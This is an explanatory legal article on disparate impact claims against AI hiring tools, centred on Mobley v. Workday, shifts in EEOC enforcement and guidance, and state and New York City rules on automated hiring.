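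How surprising a hundred rejections are depends partly on how competitive the jobs were. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about one in 2,700. If the jobs were more competitive and his chance was 2%, it would be about 13%. Neither calculation compares him with applicants of another race or age, which a disparate impact claim eventually requires. A quick rejection also doesn't show that AI was involved, because an employer's own yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant has a licence, could trigger one.

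### Employment agency, agent or toolmaker

The judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That April the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, arguing that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly "delegated authority to Workday to make at least some hiring decisions" (quoted in Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*). The brief addressed whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not whether the software discriminated. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had not brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI.

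Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued on July 12. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. She made three main rulings on the federal claims:

| Theory | Ruling | Reason |
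|---|---|---|
| Workday is an employment agency | Rejected | The complaint did not show that Workday recruits candidates for employers |
| Workday is its customers' agent | Accepted as plausible | Customers allegedly hand over the job of rejecting and advancing candidates |
| Workday intended to discriminate | Rejected | The complaint did not adequately allege intent |

The disparate impact claims survived. Lin thought the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications.

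Judge Rita Lin's test for whether a vendor is an employer's agent depends on what hiring work the employer has delegated to it. She wrote that Workday's software was allegedly "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but was recommending some candidates and rejecting others. An employer that used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40 would not make the spreadsheet's developer its agent.

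Lin also worried that Workday's position would let companies escape liability by saying they had handed hiring decisions to someone else, as Livermore Vine's *Workday facing discrimination lawsuit over AI hiring software* (2024) reported. This concern is weaker for disparate impact than for intentional discrimination, because the employer stays liable for the tool's effects. But an applicant who suspects one tool of causing 100 rejections would have to sue 100 employers, and may not know which of them had turned the tool on.

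Chang argues that the agent theory does not depend on the EEOC's opinion, so it can survive the end of judicial deference to agencies. When Congress uses a common-law term without defining it, courts normally give the term its common-law meaning. At common law, an agent agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Control is difficult to show, because an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary model or supervise each score. Chang answers that a right of control is enough even if nobody exercises it, and that employers keep that right because they can reconfigure a feature, override its results or cancel the contract.

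On this reasoning, Workday could partly help the plaintiffs by emphasizing how much its customers control, since an agent must be subject to control. Its better argument is that its customers never handed over the decision. For tools that only make recommendations, Chang's test is whether recruiters really consider the recommendations or almost always follow them. Applying this test would require evidence from each employer about what its recruiters did. Chang would not extend liability to a company that only publishes a model for employers to download and run themselves, because the company has not agreed to act for them.

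Chang expects vendors and customers to divide the cost of liability through indemnity clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. A large employer could probably negotiate such a clause more easily than the delivery company with 40 drivers.

### One collective for every applicant over 40

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to let him notify other applicants who might have age claims. Group claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) proceed as collective actions, which people must opt in to join. On May 16 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations."

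Workday objected that it does not make recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." She thought a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. She left open whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

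Lin treated the use of Workday's AI system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as one policy affecting the whole group. The applicants had different qualifications, and employers gave the scores different weight, but every applicant allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. A tool that many employers share might supply the common practice that the women in *Dukes* could not identify. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes *Dukes* on how a biased test can unite the claims of everyone who took it.

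The ruling's only immediate effect was that applicants would receive notice of the case. The court did not find that the system disadvantages older people. At this first stage, the plaintiffs needed only to make substantial allegations of a common policy, and Workday could challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered evidence.

Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) inferred from this that the collective could have hundreds of millions of members. The figure counts applications, not people, and it does not show how many of the rejections involved AI.

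In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Lin postponed ruling on that argument but let Workday exclude customers that had received no scores or had not used the AI features to screen anyone.

### How age claims differ

In January 2026 Workday argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Section 703(a)(2) of Title VII covers "employees or applicants for employment." The matching clause of the ADEA mentions only "employees," although it protects "any individual" from losing opportunities. The full federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that applicants cannot use this clause.

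Lin disagreed on March 6, 2026. Workday pointed out that Congress had failed to pass bills that would have expressly covered applicants, but she replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. She followed a 2017 decision from her own court that had not relied on deference to the EEOC. According to HR Dive, she was also persuaded on the merits by the EEOC's long-standing view that applicants are covered. HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* defends the result, arguing that discrimination law loses much of its purpose if nobody can challenge a discriminatory hiring policy. The opposing courts could answer that Congress is free to protect employees more than applicants.

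Because of the split, an applicant in Chicago could not bring this claim in a local federal court but might benefit from it by joining the nationwide collective in San Francisco. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, so the appeals court may not consider it until much later.

Age claims also have a different defence under the ADEA, which lets an employer justify a practice by proving that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age." The Supreme Court said in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this is easier than showing business necessity. The city had given its newer police officers proportionally larger raises, which left older officers worse off on average, but the Court found it reasonable for the city to want to match salaries in nearby cities. The city did not have to show that there was no less harmful way to do this.

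| | Race or sex under Title VII | Age under the ADEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over disparate impact | Employees and applicants | Employees aged 40 and over; courts disagree about applicants |
| What the employer must prove | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Whether a better alternative can defeat the defence | Yes, if the employer refuses to adopt it | Not by itself |
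| Who belongs to a group lawsuit | Everyone in the class a court certifies, usually with a right to leave | Only people who opt in |

Suppose the delivery company's software prefers drivers who took a safety course in the past ten years, which excludes more older applicants. The company could defend the preference by persuading a court that it is a reasonable way to find drivers who know the current rules. If the preference also excluded more women, the women could win under Title VII by proving that a short quiz would serve the company as well with a smaller gap between men and women, and that the company refused to use it. The older applicants could not win their age claim merely by proposing the quiz.

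The 1991 Act lets Title VII plaintiffs challenge a hiring process as a whole when they cannot separate its elements. This exception does not extend to the ADEA, so older applicants may find it harder to challenge a single score that combines many inputs, unless they can persuade the court that the score is itself a specific practice.

### The claims that survived in 2026

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three people, sex discrimination claims and further claims under California law, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin allowed the late additions, but in March she dismissed some of the California claims and gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend them.

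On June 22 the judge let the amended California claims proceed. Workday had argued that California law does not apply to applicants outside the state seeking jobs outside the state. She held that it could apply because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. The plaintiffs can therefore pursue these claims however courts read Title VII or the ADEA. Chang adds that California regulations from October 2025 define an agent to include someone who performs a function traditionally performed by an employer through an automated system. That definition supports the plaintiffs' theory under state law but does not settle what "agent" means in Title VII.

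The same ruling allowed a disability claim based on proxies to proceed. The plaintiffs allege that the tools use employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Lin had dismissed an earlier version in March because it didn't give facts showing how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

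The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. Their motion for class certification was due in January 2026, but a week before the deadline they asked for six more months. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel." The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not subpoenaed any third parties. Workday was also still producing documents, so Lin cancelled the deadline and asked the lawyers to explain how they would finish the work.

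A judge ruled on June 1 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot obtain the results to check this. They have to measure any disparity from other records, such as applications and scores. Workday would normally have to waive the privilege to rely on the tests in court.

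### The fight over class certification

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. For race and sex claims, certification would matter more than the age collective does, because class members do not have to sign up. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, or about 1.5 in every 10,000 if 100 million were eligible.

Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." Workday says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

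Workday also denies that its tools form a single system. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the plaintiffs challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. This argument is probably stronger now than it was in 2025, when the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations. Fetch in particular seems different from the other two, because a person it leaves out may lose a chance at a job they never applied for.

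The plaintiffs argue that the details do not matter if employers used all the features to score or screen applicants. Lin accepted that argument for the purpose of sending notices. She also said in 2025 that Workday could participate in a decision without making the final rejection, which partly answers the company's point about recruiters. But she must now examine the evidence more closely, and similar-sounding features could have quite different effects on Black applicants or women.

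Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

Those numbers help Workday less than they may seem to. Fewer than one in five of the employers had a feature turned on, so many applications probably received no score. But someone who applied to 20 of these employers, chosen at random, would have about a 98% chance of reaching at least one with a feature turned on. The plaintiffs would still need records showing that the employer used the feature on that person's application.

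A disparity can exist even when most people get a similar outcome. Suppose employers interview 10 of every 100 older applicants without the software and 6 of every 100 with it, while younger applicants' chances stay the same. The software would have cut older applicants' chances by 40%, but most of them would report rejection or silence either way. To detect the disparity, an expert would have to compare interview rates by age at employers that used the features and employers that did not.

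Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the discovery data did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Missing ages are a serious problem for an age claim, but the plaintiffs may be able to estimate them. In her 2025 order, Lin cited a case against Google in which the court had the parties use graduation dates as a proxy for age to identify who should receive notice. That method could misclassify people who studied later in life, and it would not supply an opinion on causation.

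### How far the case has reached

Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. In nearly four years, the case has not moved past the first of the three steps in a disparate impact claim, and no court has found that Workday's tools select any group at a lower rate.

| Step under Title VII | What the court has decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The plaintiffs' allegations are plausible | Whether the features are one practice, how large any disparity is, and whether the features caused it |
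| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Nothing | Whether the scores are valid for the jobs in question |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists, and the defendant refuses it | Nothing | Whether another model or setting would work, and who had the chance to adopt it |

Whether Workday is an agent also remains to be proved, since Lin has held only that the theory is plausible.

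The second step could be difficult for a vendor because Title VII requires a practice to be job related "for the position in question," and Workday's customers use the same features for thousands of positions. If an employer's posting asks for a diploma that the job does not need, Candidate Skills Match could favor applicants who have one. Workday could then attribute the disparity to the employer's requirement, while the employer could say that it relied on Workday's score.

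At the third step, a vendor may be easier to hold responsible than its customers, because it trained the models and can change them. The plaintiffs would need to know which versions Workday considered, and some of that information may be in the tests that the June ruling protects.

If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually. Few are likely to do so, because each would need expert evidence about software used by hundreds of employers to recover the value of one lost chance at a job.

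## What federal enforcement has stopped and what still binds employers

In 2024 the EEOC supported Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. The agency has since stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, but Mobley's suit has been able to continue because his right to sue comes from Title VII, not from the EEOC. The agency's guidance gives its interpretation of Title VII, and its enforcement policy determines which cases it investigates and takes to court.

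| | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII's disparate impact provision | Congress, though courts interpret it and could strike it down | In force since 1991 |
| EEOC guidance | A majority of the commissioners | Affirmative action and criminal records guidance rescinded; Uniform Guidelines due to follow |
| EEOC enforcement | The agency's leadership, under the President's orders | Stopped for disparate impact, still active for intentional discrimination |

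### The order to stop enforcing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any law, on the ground that such liability keeps businesses from hiring on merit. The order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, and it does not bind judges or private plaintiffs.

Two months later the EEOC asked to drop its case against Sheetz. In September 2025 it told staff in an internal memo to close, by the end of that month, every charge that rested only on disparate impact. When a charge is closed this way, the worker gets a notice of the right to sue, without a decision on whether the worker was right. Someone who received a notice on September 30, 2025, had 90 days, until December 29, to find a lawyer and sue. A worker who missed the deadline lost the federal claim over that rejection, although a new rejection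 under the same practice can support a new charge.

The EEOC changed its enforcement policy before it had enough members to change its formal guidance. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* (Today's General Counsel) reports that President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners soon after taking office, which left the agency without a quorum for much of 2025. One of them, Jocelyn Samuels, challenged her removal but dropped the challenge after the Supreme Court confirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss certain officials without cause. A second Republican appointee restored the quorum, and the EEOC voted to rescind guidance in 2026. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency's National Enforcement Plan now commits it to relying on disparate impact as little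 as possible.

In a letter to EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, Representative Bobby Scott called the change an "abandonment of its statutory mandate." Title VII offers some support for this objection as it applies to investigations, because section 706 provides that the Commission "shall" investigate a charge. The objection to the decision not to sue is much weaker, because the same section provides only that the Commission "may" bring a case.

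Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, gives an example of how the agency used to pursue these claims. In 2021 it obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job and many of the women had already worked successfully as truck drivers. Burrows also argues that disparate impact is one of the few legal incentives for employers to check whether AI hiring tools work when they are under market pressure to adopt them quickly. The incentive does not depend entirely on the EEOC, but it is weaker if employers expect fewer lawsuits.

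### The affirmative action guidelines and federal hiring

On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines and a related section of its compliance manual. The guidelines had told employers when they could consider race or sex to correct past discrimination or an imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines contradicted the text of Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions, under which the Act gives the "same protections for every 'individual.'"

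This rescission affected plans that favour a disadvantaged group, which are one way of responding to a disparity, but it did not remove any liability for disparate impact. Paretti and Goldstein (2026), in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*, note that the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), and that only the Court can overrule those decisions. The EEOC declined to say whether they are still good law. An employer with such a plan can cite Supreme Court precedent, but the EEOC is looking for preferences to challenge.

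Employers can no longer use the good-faith defence in section 713(b) for new decisions under the guidelines, but they may lose little in practice. According to DirectEmployers, the Commission found no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for hiring federal employees, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations in an interim rule that took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis (2026). OPM (2026) based the change on the Justice Department's June opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful. But it kept its requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that follows those requirements will still do much of what the Guidelines call validation. The rule does not cover private employers.

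### Two tracks for the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines through two rules. One would remove its interpretation of Title VII, including the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. The other would remove the duty to keep records.

| | Interpretation | Record-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| What would go | The four-fifths rule and the validation standards | The duty to keep data on a procedure's impact by race, sex and ethnicity, and evidence of its validity |
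| Procedure | A final rule without public comment | A proposal, public comments, then a final rule |
| Timetable in the July agenda | Final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 | Proposal in July 2026 |

Seyfarth found no explanation for the split in the agenda. It probably results from the limit on the EEOC's powers. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The validation standards are interpretive, and federal law lets agencies adopt or withdraw an interpretation without asking for public comment. The record-keeping duty is binding, so the EEOC has to ask for comment before removing it.

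Law360 reported that the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House in October; this was presumably the interpretive part. The November target passed, and the EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Until one takes effect, the Guidelines remain the EEOC's official position.

Employers must also still keep the records for now. The EEOC estimates that this requirement covers 887,869 employers and takes them 15.4 million hours a year, according to DirectEmployers. That averages about 17 hours each, but large employers account for most of the hours, and those with fewer than 100 employees can keep simpler records.

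Removing the recordkeeping duty could matter more to workers than removing the four-fifths rule. Courts have their own statistical tests but cannot use them without data. The EEOC lost *Kaplan* partly because nobody had recorded applicants' race. Without the Guidelines, an employer that keeps no such records will no longer risk the inference of adverse impact that the Guidelines allow.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the Guidelines as a safe harbour for validation and warns that rescinding them would remove that protection without ending employers' liability. It also warns employers against destroying validation studies, which may be their best evidence in a later lawsuit. Courts may still find the Guidelines' methods persuasive because those methods draw on Supreme Court decisions and decades of research.

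Suppose an employer validated a test under the Guidelines in 2024, and the rescission takes effect in January 2027. Section 713(b) could still protect hiring decisions the employer made before then in reliance on the Guidelines, if a court accepts the Guidelines as a written interpretation or opinion of the Commission. The affirmative action guidelines expressly described themselves as one, as National Law Review points out. The employer can't claim that protection for decisions it makes after the rescission takes effect, but it can still use the 2024 study to prove that the test is job related, because that defence is part of the statute.

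### The workforce reports

The EEOC also wants to stop collecting workforce data. Since 1966 it has required private employers with at least 100 employees to report each year how many men and women of each racial and ethnic group work in each broad job category. The form, called the EEO-1, covers about 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers. On July 21, 2026, the commissioners voted two to one to propose ending it, along with similar reports from unions, schools and state and local governments.

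One reason is the burden on employers, which the EEOC estimates at 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year, an average of about 72 hours and $3,700 per employer. The EEOC (2026) also argues that the form makes employers classify people by race, which the Constitution permits only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. The agency says that collecting the data from every large employer, including those no one has accused of discrimination, is not narrow enough. The same reasoning would seem to threaten the records required by the Uniform Guidelines, which the White House had renewed a month earlier.

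The proposal also predicts that employers will misuse the numbers by favouring some groups to correct an imbalance, or by assuming that a balanced workforce proves they have not discriminated. It cites *Duvall v. Novant Health* (2024), in which an appeals court held that a jury could find that race or sex motivated the firing of a white male executive during a drive to get more women and Black people into leadership. The case shows that an employer may act unlawfully on its demographic goals, but not that the EEO-1 form causes employers to do so.

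A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counselors called the prediction "unsupported speculation" and said that tracking the data prompts companies to look for unnecessary barriers in their own policies. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, cited the EEOC's current investigation into whether Vallarta, a California supermarket chain, refused to recruit, hire or promote people who are not Hispanic. The chain's EEO-1 data showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic. Kotagal's example is effective because it involves alleged intentional discrimination, which the present leadership wants to pursue.

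The reports are less useful for a disparate impact claim than the argument about them suggests. They count employees, not applicants, so they cannot show the selection rate for any test. They also do not identify which practice caused an imbalance. They mainly help investigators decide where to look, and the EEOC says it can request more specific records once someone files a charge. But that does not help when rejected applicants have no reason to suspect discrimination, as is likely when software rejects them without explanation.

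The public comment period ended on August 24, and the reporting duty remains until a final rule removes it. According to Littler, Colorado has passed a law requiring employers to report the same information to the state from July 2027, even if the federal government stops collecting it.

### What workers can do without the EEOC

A rejected applicant who files a charge can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, even if the EEOC will not pursue the case. The burdens of proof that Congress set in 1991 still apply.

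Private plaintiffs can only partly replace the EEOC. The agency can demand an employer's records before deciding whether to sue, while an applicant must usually get past a motion to dismiss before seeing them. The EEOC can also seek relief for a whole group without asking a judge to certify a class, as the Supreme Court held in *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980). Workday is contesting certification in *Mobley*. Many employers also make workers or applicants agree to individual arbitration, which can keep them out of a class action but does not bind the EEOC.

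Selection rates can also be evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a trucking company of reserving its long-distance driving jobs for white men. Only 8 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and the company had hired all 8 after the litigation began. The Supreme Court agreed that these figures, together with testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, proved a regular practice of intentional discrimination.

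An ordinary gap in a software tool's results would be much weaker evidence of intent, because the tool's criteria may offer an innocent explanation. The case for intent would be stronger if emails showed that managers wanted fewer applicants from one group or overrode the tool only for white applicants. Workers have a reason to look for such evidence, because they can recover more money if they prove intent.

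### State and city rules for hiring tools

State laws have their own enforcement agencies and routes to court, and some states have expressly applied disparate impact to automated hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that have a disparate impact on applicants. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and would still have to if the EEOC removed the federal recordkeeping duty. A court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias and how it responded to the results.

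An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and it requires them to tell people when they use it. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The amendment does not state a defence for job-related tools, so Illinois courts may have to decide whether the usual one applies.

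In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules whose examples include automated hiring tools. Under the rules, a practice's legality depends on whether it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. An employer would probably present the same validation study in a New Jersey case as in a federal one.

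Colorado's legislature passed a broad duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system materially influences a decision, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review. Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that requires notice of automated employment decisions and prevents employers from using the automation itself as a defence to a discrimination complaint. Notice and explanation could help an applicant discover a disparity, but the applicant would normally bring the claim under the state's general discrimination law.

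New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of certain hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must publish impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, and must notify applicants who live in the city. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the audit requirement.

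For a tool that scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss a larger disparity when an employer takes only the top of the ranking. The résumé ranker described earlier had an impact ratio of 0.79 when recruiters read the top half of 1,000 applications and 0.52 when they read the top 50. Its audit would report about 0.79 in both cases.

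Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly when applicants do not know that an employer used a covered tool.

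### One tool with an impact ratio of 0.7

Suppose a retailer uses a scoring tool to choose whom to interview for office jobs in several states. Of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, 400 and 280 pass, respectively. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio is 0.70, and the gap is 5.7 standard deviations. The retailer has never checked whether the scores predict performance, and there is no sign that anyone chose the tool because of race.

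| Who might act | Law | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected Black applicant anywhere in the country | Title VII | Sue for disparate impact after getting a notice from the EEOC |
| The EEOC | Title VII | It has the power to sue over the disparity but would be very unlikely to use it |
| An applicant in California, Illinois or New Jersey | State discrimination law | Complain to the state agency or pursue a claim in court under that state's procedures |
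| An applicant in New York City | The city's Human Rights Law | Sue for disparate impact without first going to the EEOC |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Fine the retailer if it has not audited the tool, published the results or notified applicants |

The first step of the Title VII claim would be strong, since the disparity is large by either measure and the tool's pass mark is a specific practice to challenge. The retailer would then need to show that the scores are job related, but it has no study. It could commission one during the lawsuit, as the Albemarle mill did, but it would have to accept whatever the study found. If the tool came from a vendor, an applicant could also try to sue the vendor as the retailer's agent, the theory at issue in Mobley.

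A state claim avoids the argument over the EEOC, but it may cover fewer people. If a fifth of the applicants applied in New Jersey and passed at the same rates, 80 of 200 white applicants and 56 of 200 Black applicants would pass. The tool would be no fairer and the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would fall to 2.5 standard deviations. With a tenth of the applicants, the gap would be 1.8 standard deviations, too small for most courts to rule out chance.

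The retailer can replace the tool before its next round of hiring, or test whether a lower pass mark for everyone would meet the needs of the job equally well. If it lowers the mark only for Black applicants, white applicants could sue for intentional discrimination, and the EEOC would probably be willing to help them.
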